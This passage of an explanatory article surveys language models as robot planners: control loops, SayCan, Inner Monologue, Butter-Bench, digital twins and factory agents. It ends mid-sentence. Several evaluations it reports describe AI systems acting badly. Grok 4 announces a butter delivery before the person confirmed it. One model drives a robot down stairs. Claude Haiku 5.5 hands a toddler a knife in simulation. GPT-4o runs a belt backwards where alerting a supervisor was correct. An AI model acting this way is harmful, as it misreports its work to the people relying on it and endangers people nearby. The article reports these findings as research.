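# Language models as planners for robots, and why planning over ready-made movements leaves out fine motor control

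## How robots are controlled and where a language model can be attached

In language-model planning, a language model, which is a program that produces text, generates the steps a robot should take, and other software carries out the movements. Researchers have built such systems since about 2022. A typical one turns "clean up the spill" into "find the sponge, pick it up, wipe the table" and passes each step to a prepared routine. Critics say that wiping is the hard part of using a sponge, and that a model that only names movements leaves out low-level control, which means setting joint positions, speeds or forces many times a second in response to sensor readings.

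### Joints, motors and feedback

A robot arm is a chain of rigid links connected by joints, each driven by a motor. In the university textbook *Modern Robotics*, Lynch and Park (2017) define a mechanism's degrees of freedom as the smallest number of values needed to specify where every part of it is. A door has one, the angle at its hinge. A coin lying flat on a table has three, two for its position and one for the direction it faces. A coin in the air has six, three for its position and three for its orientation. Each ordinary joint gives an arm one degree of freedom, so an arm needs at least six of them to hold an object at any position and angle within its reach. Many research arms have seven.

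The motor supplies torque, or turning force. In a good electric motor the torque is proportional to the current, so one might expect to run an arm simply by choosing currents. Tedrake (2020), in *Robotic Manipulation*, the notes for a course at MIT, explains why this fails. Builders prefer small, fast motors and put gears between motor and joint, often at around 100 to 1, and the friction and play in the gears spoil the proportion. The usual remedy is to measure the joint and correct it. If e is the error, meaning the wanted angle minus the measured one, the controller sets

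τ = k_p · e + k_d · (de/dt) + k_i · ∫ e dt

where τ is the torque and the three k's are constants that an engineer tunes. The k_p term acts as a spring that pulls the joint towards its target. The k_d term damps the swing. The k_i term grows for as long as any error remains, and it matters more than it may seem to. Lynch and Park take as their example a one-kilogram link whose weight sits ten centimetres from its hinge. Without the k_i term, a command to stand out horizontally leaves the link drooping at the angle where the spring's pull balances gravity, which with their numbers is about 23 degrees too low.

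This kind of control is closed-loop, meaning that the robot measures and corrects its movement as it acts. An open-loop controller carries out a fixed sequence without measuring the results, and its errors accumulate. The control frequency is how often the loop runs, in hertz (Hz), and Lynch and Park put the normal range at hundreds to a few thousand hertz. Franka Robotics' arms, which are common in laboratories, take commands and return measurements at 1,000 Hz, according to the company's *Franka Control Interface Overview*. A program that controls such an arm directly has at most a millisecond per cycle, and the arm accepts only answers that arrive quickly, according to ROS's *Class Robot*, a reference page for the arm's software library. A language model that takes two seconds to reply would miss 2,000 cycles.

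Control is harder when a robot touches things. A robot writing on a chalkboard has to control both its motion along the board and its force against it. It cannot set motion and force independently in the same direction, because if it imposes the movement, the board determines the force. Roboticists call a task contact-rich when its success depends on contact forces, as in folding cloth or inserting a plug.

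People who give a robot a task usually care about where its hand goes rather than its joint angles. Calculating the hand's position from the joint angles is straightforward and has one answer. The reverse calculation, inverse kinematics, may have several answers or none. For example, you can keep a fingertip still on a table while moving your elbow, so different joint angles can put the finger in the same place. Inverse kinematics also doesn't provide a path to the chosen position, so a motion planner searches for one that avoids collisions and respects the limits of the joints. TU Berlin's *Robotics Essentials*, a set of lecture slides, gives the standard method for reaching a point: find a final posture, find a path to it, then run a feedback controller that sends the motor commands to follow the path.

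A motor primitive packages some or all of this control as a ready-made routine with a name, such as "grasp the cup". Other software calls the routine by name, and it then runs without further decisions from the caller. The caller has only the name, whether the routine is a fixed list of positions, a feedback loop that responds to a force sensor in the wrist, or a trained network.

### Planning and moving before language models

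The split between planning and moving is much older than language models. Between 1966 and 1972, the research institute SRI developed Shakey, a wheeled robot with a television camera. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) describes its software as a stack. Low-level actions such as ROLL and TILT operated the vehicle. Above them was a library of intermediate-level actions such as PUSH and GO TO, each preprogrammed with its own perception and error correction. A planning program called STRIPS combined these actions into sequences, and an executive program ran and monitored them. The makers of this first planner-driven robot chose to leave out fine motor control. They gave Shakey no arm, and in their 1966 ground rules they dismissed articulated limbs and "delicate grasping abilities" as irrelevant to their purpose of studying how programs could direct a machine's actions.

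In the early designs, the world could change while the robot was still planning, and if one step went wrong, the robot ran the remaining steps in a situation they weren't meant for. Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, calls the result "running researcher syndrome", after the person chasing the robot to press its emergency stop. Around 1990, at least three groups, working more or less independently, reached the same solution. A fast controller held a library of hand-written behaviours, such as following a wall. Each behaviour was a feedback loop quick enough to be stable and able to detect its own failure. A slow deliberator did the planning, and a sequencer between the two chose which behaviour to run next and set its parameters. Gat thought there were three layers because the controller uses current readings, the sequencer uses memories of the past and the deliberator uses predictions,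 and each kind of information goes out of date in its own way. A language model is slow but holds a lot of knowledge, which suits it to the deliberator's role, and the first builders to use one gave it roughly that role.

### Language models and tool calls

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers then usually train it further on human judgements of its answers. *Large Model Empowered Embodied AI* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes the development from early text-only systems to ones that also accept images and sound. The 2026 essay *Robot-Use Agents* still applies "LLM" to agents such as Claude that work with much besides language. To act on anything outside itself, the model makes a tool call. The software around it, called the harness, gives it a list of functions with a description of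 each. The model writes the name of a function and the values to go with it, the harness runs the function, and the result (a number, an error message, a new camera image) comes back as further input. A tool call can request a whole movement, such as `pick_up("plug")`, or specify the torque for each of seven joints.

### Four command levels

The model's output can therefore enter at almost any point in the chain between a task and the current in a motor. Song, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied Robot Manipulation in the Era of Foundation Models*, divide that chain into planning, the generation of movements, and actuation. They stress that a plan is not yet something a robot can execute. For comparing systems it helps to cut more finely, by the kind of command that the language model issues:

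1. A named primitive. The model picks a routine from a list, as in SayCan, a system of 2022.
2. A program. The model writes code that calls functions for perception and movement, a pattern that Song and colleagues credit to a system called Code as Policies.
3. A gripper position. The model says where the hand should go next, and software below it works out the joint movements.
4. A joint command. The model itself sets the angles, speeds or torques of the joints.

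Suppose a robot has to put a plug into a wall socket. The pins fit with little room to spare, and the gripper may well hide them from the camera in the last centimetre.

With named primitives, the model outputs only a sequence of calls such as `insert(plug, socket)`. It selects which object goes where and in what order, so that the plug is picked up, then inserted, and then the lamp is switched on. The routine handles everything else: the grip, the angle of approach, how hard to push, and what to do when a pin catches on the rim. If the routine reports failure, the model can call it again or try a different one. If the list has no insertion routine, the model cannot supply one. The model may also call for a sensible-sounding step that the arm cannot perform, since plans made purely in language often break geometric or contact constraints, as Song and colleagues note.

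The model can specify much more when it writes a program. For example, the program might locate the socket, bring the plug to two centimetres in front of it, and advance until the wrist sensor reads five newtons. If the plug has not gone in far enough, the program would back off, shift the plug a millimetre and try again. The model chooses the order, the thresholds and the search pattern, but people still write the functions for locating and moving, and the controllers beneath them. The program can then run without the model.

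In *Ground Manipulator Primitive Tasks to Executable Actions using Large Language Models*, Cao and Lee (2023) tested how well four models of the time could choose such forces. For each of 30 tasks, the model had to fill in a short function saying whether the robot should control position or force in every direction of movement and rotation, and at what value. One worked example, for turning a screw, specified a downward force of five newtons and a rotation of five radians per second. Every model failed every task when given no examples. GPT-4 did best with five examples, getting 25 tasks right, including inserting a peg into a pegboard and a graphics card into its slot, the tasks most similar to inserting a plug. Among its mistakes, it gave the same answer for a childproof bottle as for an ordinary one, although the childproof cap needs force in the opposite direction. Cao and Lee checked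 the answers against a list of requirements but did not run them on a robot, so the results don't show whether a robot could use them to complete the tasks.

When the language model is attached at the level of gripper positions, it stays involved throughout. It receives a camera image, outputs a correction such as "four millimetres left, ten forward, tilt down two degrees", and gets a new image once the arm has moved. Lower layers handle inverse kinematics, the path and joint control. This is a closed loop, but a slow one. If the pins are a millimetre off and hit the faceplate, the arm cannot reach the commanded position. The error persists, and a plain position controller with a k_i term pushes harder and harder until the model's next output arrives or a safety limit stops the arm. The model sets only the position, while the force results from the controller pushing the arm against the wall.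 Engineers can limit the force by making the arm yield like a spring, but the lower layers handle that too.

If the model gives joint commands, it must also do the inverse kinematics. It has to turn "ten millimetres forward" into changes at six or seven joints, and if it commands torques, it must also account for the weight of the arm and the resistance of the socket. The arm's own controller still runs beneath these commands. Most arms accept only position commands, and Tedrake points out that on the torque-controlled arm he uses, the manufacturer's controller always adds corrections for gravity and the gears. Franka Robotics' controller also compensates for gravity and friction when it receives torque commands. Franka's interface accepts joint positions and hand positions too, so the choice between the third and fourth levels can be a software setting on the same arm.

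Discussions of language models in robotics often confuse the level of a command with the speed of the control loop. A model that sets seven joint angles every five seconds is issuing joint commands, but it is not doing low-level control, because it cannot react to a pin that catches and slips within a tenth of a second. A model can also write a controller, a small program that turns sensor readings into motor commands 1,000 times a second, so that the fast loop is the model's work even though the model takes no part while it runs. In 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tried several of these arrangements, in which the model set motor torques directly, wrote controller code, trained a controller, or gave high-level steering instructions to a pretrained network.

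When a language model works only at the upper levels and the robot inserts a plug, the skill of insertion comes from somewhere else. An engineer may have written the routine, or a network may have learned it from people's recorded demonstrations. In either case the robot has fine motor control, but the language model doesn't provide it. Or the routine may work only for one plug in one socket and fail when the socket is loose, in which case the robot has no general insertion skill. Carvalho and Nolfi go further and argue that ready-made primitives cannot give fine control at all. We therefore need to find out whether each system has solved fine motor control, handed it to something else, or left it out.

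## SayCan: choosing the next action from a fixed list of skills

Google researchers built SayCan in 2022 so that a robot could act on requests in ordinary language. In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) gave the robot a fixed list of named primitives, which they called skills, such as "pick up the sponge" and "go to the table". A language model helps choose which skill runs next.

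Earlier that year, in *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) had tested what language models could plan with no view of their surroundings and no reports on how each step went. They asked GPT-3 and similar models for plans for 88 household tasks, then tried to run the plans in VirtualHome, a simulated home. Human judges accepted 78% of the plans from the largest GPT-3, and only 70% of the plans written by other people, though those people had to use a restrictive editor. But the simulator could run just 8% of GPT-3's plans. A plan failed if it used a word the simulator did not recognise, or if it left out a step such as opening the fridge before taking out the milk. When the researchers replaced each step with the most similar of 47,522 permitted steps, the simulator could run 73% of the plans, but the judges accepted only 66%. Huang and colleagues assumed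 that some low-level controller could carry out the movements for a step like "grab cup".

Even a permitted step may be impossible when the robot reaches it, for example because no sponge is in sight or the gripper is already full. SayCan's main addition was to check whether the robot can carry out a step at that moment.

### How SayCan chooses

When someone tells the robot, "I spilled my drink, can you help?", SayCan uses its language model, PaLM, to score each skill on the list rather than to write a reply. The score is the probability PaLM assigns to the skill's description as the next step of a plan. The prompt includes 17 example plans that set the format.

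A value function then estimates how likely each skill is to succeed from the robot's present position. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from a reward, a value function predicts the total reward to come. Ahn and colleagues set the reward at 1 if the robot completed the skill and 0 if it didn't, so the predicted reward is also the probability of success. SayCan multiplies the two numbers and runs the skill with the highest product:

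π* = argmax over π of p(ℓ_π | i) · p(c_π | s, ℓ_π)

Here π is a skill, ℓ_π is its description, i is the request and the steps chosen so far, s is the present state, and c_π is the event that the skill succeeds. The formula assumes that a skill that fails contributes nothing, and that the probability that a successful skill helps is the probability PaLM gives to its description. The second assumption is only approximate, since the probability of a phrase depends on its wording as well as its usefulness. Ahn and colleagues found that a misspelling, or "a" in place of "an", could distort the scores, and that too many apples in the prompt's examples distorted the score for apples.

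The table shows one choice, with invented numbers. The robot is in the middle of the kitchen, and the sponge is on a counter a few metres away.

| Skill | Language model's score | Estimated chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Go to the trash can | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.14 |

Going by the language model's score alone, the robot would try to "pick up the sponge" and close its gripper on air. The product is highest for "find a sponge", so the robot drives to the counter. SayCan then adds "find a sponge" to the text of the plan and scores the whole list again. With the sponge now in view, the chance of picking it up might rise to 0.70 and the language model's score for doing so to 0.80, which gives 0.56, the highest product in the second round. The cycle repeats until "done" has the highest product.

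On the real robot, SayCan responded to a spill by finding a sponge, picking it up and bringing it to the person. It did not wipe up the spill, because its list had no skill for wiping.

### What does the moving

The robot picks things up with a neural network that learned by imitation. Over 11 months, operators used virtual-reality controllers to steer ten robots through 68,000 demonstrations. Ahn and colleagues added 12,000 successful attempts that the robots had made on their own. Picking runs in a closed loop, in which the network takes in a camera image, outputs the next movement of the hand, gripper and wheeled base, and repeats this with a new image until it outputs a signal to stop.

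The other skills are more conventional. To put an object down, the robot follows a path from a motion planner, lowers its hand until it touches a surface, and opens the gripper. To drive somewhere, it uses a navigation program to reach stored coordinates. Ahn and colleagues supplied the locations of the objects in advance, so "find a sponge" involves no searching.

The estimates of success were a similar mixture. Only picking used the learned value function, whose raw output had to be rescaled so that 0.2 or less counted as impossible and 0.5 or more as certain. The estimate for driving came from the distance. The estimate for putting something down was always 1, on the reasoning that the language model would suggest this only after a pick.

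SayCan therefore relies on a trained network and some hand-written routines for fine motor control, and the language model cannot improve either. Improving the robot's grasp requires more demonstrations or a better training method.

### Results in two kitchens

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions, from single skills to requests that needed ten or more in a row. They used 15 objects and five locations, first in a mock kitchen where the robot had learned its skills and then in a real office kitchen. Three people judged whether each plan would satisfy the request, regardless of how well the robot carried it out. Three people also watched the robot and judged whether it had completed the request. A plan or a performance counted as a success if two of the three agreed that it was.

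| Test | Right plan | Task completed | Completed, as a share of right plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mock kitchen, 101 instructions | 84% | 74% | 88% |
| Real kitchen, 101 instructions | 81% | 60% | 74% |
| Drawer tasks, 21 trials | 100% | 33% | 33% |

In the real kitchen, SayCan's planning success rate fell by three percentage points and its execution success rate by 14. A plan such as bringing a sponge to a spill still works in an unfamiliar room, but the arm has to handle different surfaces and a different view. Execution fell most for instructions that spelled out the steps, such as picking up an apple and moving it to the trash. SayCan planned 93% of these correctly in the real kitchen but completed only 47%.

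The drawer tasks show the gap most clearly. Every plan was right, but the robot often failed to open the drawer wide enough or close it fully, and it never managed to put both a Coke and a Pepsi away. Of all the skills in the trials, opening a drawer probably depends most on contact, since the hand has to keep its grip while the runners constrain its path. Ahn and colleagues had kept drawers out of the main test because the skill was too unreliable, and they chose the other skills partly for how well they worked. The 74% was therefore measured only on skills the robot performed well. The researchers named the range and quality of the skills as the system's main bottleneck.

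Planning still affected how often the robot completed its tasks. When Ahn and colleagues replaced PaLM with FLAN, a weaker language model, and kept the same arm and skills, the share of correct plans in the mock kitchen fell from 84% to 70% and the share of completed tasks from 74% to 61%. When they removed the value function instead, correct plans fell to 67%. The drop was largest for requests that depended on the robot's situation, such as whether it already held the can, where correct plans fell from 64% to 18%. They attributed 65% of the full system's planning errors to the language model and 35% to the value function's estimates of success. On long requests, the language model often ended the plan too early, for example by planning to bring one object when the person had asked for two.

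### When a skill fails unseen

A robot can fail because the system chose the wrong skill, as when it stops after one object, or because the right skill went wrong and the language model received no report of it. SayCan handled this second kind of failure poorly. If the gripper closes beside the sponge, the plan's text still contains "pick up the sponge", so the language model gives a high score to bringing the sponge to the person, and the navigation program can drive there. The robot may arrive with an empty hand and then try to put the sponge down, since the estimate for putting down is always 1.

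In *Inner Monologue*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2022) tried to fix this by adding reports to the plan's text. After each skill, a program trained to recognise success added a line on whether the skill had worked, and another line listed the objects in view. They compared this method with SayCan in 120 trials in a real kitchen. In some trials a person interfered to make a skill fail, so the robot had to try again or change its plan. SayCan completed 31% of all tasks. Adding reports of success or failure raised this to 49%, and also adding the list of objects raised it to 60%. When someone interfered with tasks that combined driving and handling objects, SayCan completed none, while the version with both reports completed 75%.

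People supplied the list of objects in the kitchen, so the robot did not achieve the 60% autonomously. In a smaller tabletop test, an image-recognition program listed the objects and simple rules judged success. Huang, Xia and colleagues also added random errors of a few millimetres to the arm's movements. A planner that received the object list only once, at the start, completed 20% of the tasks, while one that received an updated list and the success judgement after every step completed 90%. There were only ten runs of each of two tasks, but the difference is too large to put down to chance.

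These reports give the language model feedback for planning but don't change the arm's own control loop, so after a failed grasp the model can only try again or choose another object. Trying again works when the errors are random, like those added in the tabletop tests. When a block was too heavy to lift, a second attempt would have been useless. After a person explained the problem, the language model proposed finding a lighter block. A false report of success also leaves the model unaware of the failure.

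Later planners usually take camera images as input and replan as they go. Developers mostly chose how often to replan by habit until Wang, Karnik and colleagues (2025) tested different frequencies in *Using Language Models as Closed-Loop High-Level Planners for Robotics Applications*. They gave three inexpensive models of the time, from OpenAI, Google and Meta, the skills of picking up an object and placing it at given coordinates. The models had to sort blocks, groceries or fruit into a basket or onto a plate. A motion planner carried out each step and rejected any that would cause a collision. Wang and colleagues ran 50 trials for each model in each of four settings, and varied whether the model could replan, how often it did so, and whether it received its previous plan.

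The robot got all the objects into place more often when it could replan after a failed step. This held in all 12 combinations of model and setting, with an average improvement of 21.7%. Most of the improvement came from correcting bad coordinates, but mistakes about which object belonged where did not become rarer. Replanning every two steps gave the highest completion rate in ten of the 12 combinations, though the advantage was statistically significant in only two. Wang and colleagues point out that each new plan can remove mistakes but can also introduce them.

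Giving the planners the previous plan, along with a record of which steps had worked, made a larger difference. It raised completion in 21 of 24 comparisons, by 28.2% on average, and some planners failed almost completely without it. This fits the kitchen trials, where the robot also gained most from knowing what had already happened. However, only the robot moved things in these settings, and frequent replanning should help more in a kitchen where people take things away.

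### Butter-Bench: choosing without an arm

When a robot with an arm fails at a household task, it can be hard to tell whether the plan or the hand movements caused the failure. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a robot without a hand, a small wheeled base with a camera and a tray. The robot's software already handles mapping, route planning and obstacles. The language model calls functions such as driving a set distance, turning, going to a point on the map, taking a photo and sending a message. The job is to deliver butter in a home, and the test consists of one complete delivery and five partial tasks, such as finding the packages at the door and working out which one holds the butter. Three people did the same tasks through a web page with the same functions, without knowing the layout beforehand.

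People completed 95% of the tasks on average. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40% (12 of 30 runs), Claude Opus 4.1 completed 37%, and GPT-5 completed 30%. Each task was run only five times, so the ranking of the leading models is unreliable, but all of them were far behind the people.

Many of the failures were simply wrong choices. In one task, the robot was supposed to notice that the recipient had left the place marked on the map and ask where they had gone. All six models failed every run. In another, the robot had to wait until the person confirmed taking the butter, but Grok 4 announced the delivery and sent the robot back to its charger six seconds later. Claude Opus 4.1 picked out the right bag in a photo, turned the robot too far while trying to get a better view, and gave up because it was disoriented.

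Some errors arose between choosing a skill and carrying it out. In one case, a model sent the robot towards some stairs to photograph them as a warning, but misjudged the distance and drove it over the edge. The wheels moved correctly, but the drive command needs a distance, and the model gave a wrong one. When a skill takes a distance or a coordinate, the accuracy of the movement depends partly on the language model.

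Sharrock and colleagues did not think that choosing the next action was what limited robots in 2025. They noted that the company Figure ran its household robot with a fairly small language model above a trained action model, a network that turns images and instructions into movements. They thought the action model was the limit for unloading a dishwasher or folding clothes, and they expected the language model to matter more as movement improved. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works*, a 2026 review of what robots can do, also forecasts that general-purpose models will do more of the work of deciding what to do and tracking progress.

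The Butter-Bench scores date from October 2025, and all the leading models tested now have successors. Spatial reasoning, one of the weak points, has improved a great deal. In *Blueprint-Bench 2*, a newer test by Andon Labs, the company behind Butter-Bench, models draw floor plans from photographs of apartments, and Gemini 4 Carbon matches the human score of 0.586. This does not establish that the same model would succeed at delivering butter, because drawing a plan of an apartment is easier to check and correct than navigating one.

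*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five current Claude models in six everyday scenarios in December 2026. The models nearly always acted safely in written versions of the scenarios, but they often misread their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The scenarios were meant to provoke failures, so the rate is a poor guide to ordinary use. But since the same models did well in the written versions, it is more likely that Haiku misread what was in front of the robot than that it didn't know what toddlers should have.

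A fixed list of skills can also limit a capable model. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports a trial of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a two-armed robot at Toloka, a company that sells training data. When Astra selected ready-made movements from text descriptions, it succeeded 25% of the time on the simpler of two tests. When it worked from camera images and directed the movements itself, it succeeded 90% of the time on the harder test, compared with 30% for a conventional control program. Because the tests differed, these figures do not isolate the effect of the list.

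## Simulators and digital twins as tools of the language model

In the Butter-Bench trials, a language model misjudged a distance and drove its robot over the edge of some stairs. It had no way to try the movement first, which is what a simulator provides. A simulator is a program that stores a scene as shapes, masses and other numbers, and calculates in small time steps how the scene changes when something moves or pushes. A digital twin is a software model of one particular machine or plant, kept up to date with data from the real one. Some twins include a simulator, while others only report what the machines are doing and pass commands to them.

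Language models use simulators and digital twins to predict what will happen, to operate machines, and to train controllers. In *Sensory-Motor Control with Large Language Models via Iterative Policy Refinement*, Carvalho and Nolfi (2025) write that systems combining language models with simulators, digital twins or robots "are not designed to support low-level sensory–motor control". This is true of prediction and of most work with digital twins, but not of training, which produces a low-level controller.

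### Asking a physics engine what will happen

Liu and colleagues built Mind's Eye in 2022 to help language models answer questions about physics. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026) describes how the system runs a physics simulation and gives the outcome to the language model, which uses it to answer. For example, if someone asks which of two balls will roll further after leaving a ramp, the simulator calculates both paths, and the system adds a line such as "the steel ball rolled further" to the model's input. The model no longer has to work out the motion itself, which it did badly when it had learned about motion only from text.

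A simulator's raw output is a long list of positions and speeds, with one set for every time step. Language models reason better about events such as collisions than about these lists, so *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* uses learned pieces of code to search the list for patterns and pass those to the model.

When a language model uses a simulator to answer a question, nothing moves, so there is no control loop. Researchers have also applied the idea to robots. In *SIMPACT* (2025), for example, a model that accepts images uses a simulator to plan a robot's actions. A robot that has to push a tall box across a table could try a high push in simulation, find that the box topples, and choose a lower one. During the real push, however, feedback has to come from the arm's own controller, because the simulation is already over.

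### Why a trial run cannot replace feedback during contact

A simulation needs a number for everything that affects the result, and some of the most important numbers in contact are unknown until the robot touches something. Friction is the simplest case. Two fingers that each press with force N can hold an object of mass m only if

2μN ≥ mg

where μ is the coefficient of friction between finger and object, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A half-kilogram bottle weighs 4.9 newtons. If μ is 0.5, each finger must press with at least 4.9 newtons. If the bottle is wet and μ is 0.25, each must press with 9.8. A plan that the simulator approved at 6 newtons would drop the wet bottle, and a camera may not show that it is wet. A robot that senses the bottle starting to slip can simply squeeze harder.

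Compliance, the amount by which things give way under force, is just as hard to know in advance. Suppose an arm, its gripper and a wall socket together behave like a spring with a stiffness of 50 newtons per millimetre. If the socket is a tenth of a millimetre closer than the robot estimates, the robot presses with 5 newtons more than planned. If it is two millimetres closer, the extra force is 100 newtons, which could break the plug. The stiffness depends on how the robot grips the plug and how firmly the socket is screwed to the wall.

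Errors in position change the outcome of a movement as well as the force of contact. A pin that slides into its hole in the simulation may in reality sit a fraction of a millimetre to the side and catch on the rim. The rest of the plan then no longer fits the situation, as happened with the early planning robots.

The robot can run the simulation many times with different values and choose an action that works in all of them, which often helps. For example, pressing with 10 newtons holds the bottle whether it is wet or dry. But the same force would crush a paper cup that collapses at 8 newtons. And if the robot knows a socket's position only to within a millimetre and the pins have a fifth of a millimetre to spare, no single path fits every possible socket position. More computing beforehand doesn't help, because the robot can get the missing information only through contact, so it has to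 touch the socket and correct its movement.

An inaccurate simulator can also mislead a language model in processes slower than insertion, such as mixing. Xia (2026), in *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, describes an experiment in which language-model agents controlled a simulated mixing container. The agents read a summary of the container's state, changed the order of the inputs or the intensity of the mixing, and read the new state. Xia warns that if the simulator omits or distorts part of the real process, the agents can arrive at settings that look plausible but are physically invalid. He treats their results as hypotheses to check in a real experiment.

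### Running a factory through its digital twin

In a factory, a digital twin can give a language model a current report of what each machine is doing, which is more reliable than a prediction. *Control Industrial Automation System with Large Language Model Agents* (Xia, Jazdi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system at the University of Stuttgart that uses a digital twin to connect language models to a laboratory production line with conveyors, a storage station and a robot arm. A manager agent, a language model with instructions for planning, divides a request into tasks, and an operator agent for each station chooses the commands.

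A single decision takes about a second. At 12:05:00 in one log, a sensor detects a workpiece at the entrance to a conveyor, which changes a value in the programmable logic controller (PLC), the industrial computer that runs the machine. A program called the data observer uses hand-written rules to turn the change into a timestamped English sentence, which it adds to an event log. The operator agent receives the events for its station, a description of the sensors, a list of functions it may call and a standard procedure to follow. It outputs a short reason and a function call. At 12:05:01 the log records the call `conveyor_2_run('forward', 13)`, which runs the belt forward for 13 seconds. Other software passes the call to the PLC, which switches the motor on.

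A whole request takes longer. The next table follows one from the user's task to the command for the robot arm.

| Time in the log | Event | Who or what produced it |
|---|---|---|
| 12:04:23 | Task: retrieve a white plastic cylinder from storage | Manager agent |
| 12:04:45 | A carrier arrives at the conveyor | Sensor, through the twin |
| 12:04:45 | Run the conveyor forward for 13 seconds | Operator agent |
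| 12:04:47 | The carrier passes the sensor | Sensor, through the twin |
| 12:04:55 | Look up where the cylinder is | Operator agent |
| 12:04:53 | The cylinder is on shelf A_13 | Inventory, through the twin |
| 12:04:54 | Pick the workpiece from A_13 | Operator agent |
| 12:04:54 | The arm has started picking | Twin |

The request takes 31 seconds to reach the arm, 22 of them before a carrier arrives. (The lookup is timestamped later than its answer, so one of the two times must be wrong.) The last command contains only a shelf number, which is enough because the factory keeps parts in known places and a prepared routine performs the grasp.

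The PLC and the arm's own controller therefore run the fast control loops, which the language model is too slow to run. In *Incorporating Large Language Models into Production Systems for Enhanced Task Automation*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reported that a reply took between 0.1 and 1 second on a local server with two powerful graphics processors, and between 1 and 10 seconds from a cloud service. Their system consults the model only when the machines can pause, or when nothing that happens in the meantime would change the decision. Giving the conveyor a fixed running time also helps, because the belt then stops even if the next command is late.

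The models followed instructions better than they improvised. Xia and colleagues tested them on 68 routine situations and 32 unexpected ones, such as a missing part or a failed sensor. GPT-4o gave the correct command in every routine case but in only 41% of the unexpected ones. When a conveyor failed to move forward, for example, the correct response was to alert a supervisor, but the model tried running the belt backwards to clear a possible jam. A human operator might well have done the same, so the score probably understates how sensible the commands were. Even a sensible guess, however, can cause damage on a production line.

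After further training on example situations, GPT-4o got all 100 right. The researchers appear to have tested the model on the same cases it had learned from, so this result is weak evidence of how well it would handle new situations. They noted that anything below 100% is too unreliable for direct control of a production line, and suggested that the model propose actions for a person to approve.

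Xia maintains this position in his 2026 dissertation. People monitored the experiments throughout. He recommends ordinary PLC programs for simple, repetitive work, where they are faster and more reliable. He considers language models worth using when there are too many possible situations for engineers to write a rule for each. The models also need an accurate digital twin with a description of every function, which many older plants lack.

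*Agentic AI-enabled Semantic Commissioning of a Cognitive Digital Twin for Reconfigurable Manufacturing* (2026) describes a shift in 2025 and 2026 from high-level planning to "autonomous low-level execution", in which agents operate PLCs without anyone writing a script for each task. In factory software, "low-level" means close to the machine, so an agent that tells a PLC to start a motor is working at a low level. A roboticist would still call this high-level control, because the agent sends one command every few seconds and the PLC does the regulating.

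### The four systems behind Carvalho and Nolfi's claim

Carvalho and Nolfi cite four papers (references 22 to 25) as examples of language models combined with simulators, digital twins or robots. They say the models in such systems typically act as planners, which propose sequences of tool calls or combine ready-made actions. That description fits two of the four papers well.

Kannan, Venkatesh and Min (2023), in *SMART-LLM*, had a language model plan household tasks for teams of one to four robots. The model divides an instruction into smaller tasks, works out which robots have the skills for each, and writes a program that assigns them. If an object is too heavy for one robot, the model can assign two. Kannan and colleagues assume every skill already exists and the program can call it by name. They ran some of their tests in AI2-THOR, a simulated home, in place of a real house, but the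 model did not use the simulator as a tool.

The other clear planner is LLM-as-BT-Planner (Ao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), in which a language model generates behaviour trees. A behaviour tree arranges a robot's actions and their conditions in branches. *Automatic Behavior Tree Expansion with LLMs for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) explains that a signal called a tick travels from the root of the tree to its leaves, and that the robot can react to changes while people can still read and check the plan. If the robot drops a cube, for example, the condition "holding the cube" fails at the next tick and the tree returns to the picking action. This feedback is faster than asking the language model again, but it only selects among actions. *BTGenBot-2* (Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci, 2026) uses the same arrangement with a much smaller language model, which builds the tree from a list of the robot's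 action primitives.

Gill, Vyas and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants*, come closer to control. They tested whether a language model could keep a plant with four tanks, a pump and several valves working when a pipe clogged. The model reads the state of the plant and proposes settings for the valves and the pump. A digital twin simulates the effect, and a program checks the result against fixed rules. If a proposal fails, a second language-model agent revises it. With a plain-text description of the plant, GPT-4o chose all 15 actions correctly and needed only one revision. When the researchers described the same plant in simulation code instead, the model chose 12 correctly and failed three times to adjust the pump.

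This is the only one of the four that tested a digital twin as a tool for the model. The model is only partly a planner here, since it sets the pump's power itself. The "real" plant was also a simulation, so the test could not show what happens when a twin differs from its plant. The experiment also had weaker safeguards than the design, in which a safety system takes over when the model runs out of attempts. The published procedure for the experiment sends the last proposal to the plant anyway.

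The description least fits *Autonomous Industrial Control using an Agentic Framework with Large Language Models* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2024). Vyas and Mercangöz gave a language model the temperature of a small electric heater and had it output 1 for on or 0 for off. The model was supposed to switch the heater off above 27 °C and on again below 25 °C, which is a thermostat's job and requires no planning. A second agent checked each answer, and a third corrected mistakes. The general design includes a digital twin, but Vyas and Mercangöz left it out of the experiment because the task was so simple.

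In 40 minutes of controlling the temperature, GPT-4o made 554 decisions, about one every four seconds, and GPT-4 made 128, about one every 19 seconds. GPT-4 was right 96% of the time after corrections, yet it kept the temperature less steady than any other model in the test, including GPT-3.5, which made far more mistakes. While GPT-4 worked out its next answer, its previous command stayed in force and the heater kept heating. Vyas and Mercangöz concluded that such agents may be unsuitable for systems that change quickly.

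Carvalho and Nolfi are therefore right that none of these four systems provides low-level control, but the reasons differ. Two of them leave movement to ready-made skills, so a faster model would not improve the grip of SMART-LLM's robots. The tank system takes time to check each proposal in a simulation before acting. In the heater experiment, the model controls the device directly and is limited only by its speed, so a faster model would regulate the temperature better. The list also omits the systems in which a language model and a simulator together produce fast control.

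### Writing the training for a controller

Reinforcement learning needs a reward. For a four-legged robot that should run, an engineer might begin with

r = v − a · |tilt| − b · Σ τ_i²

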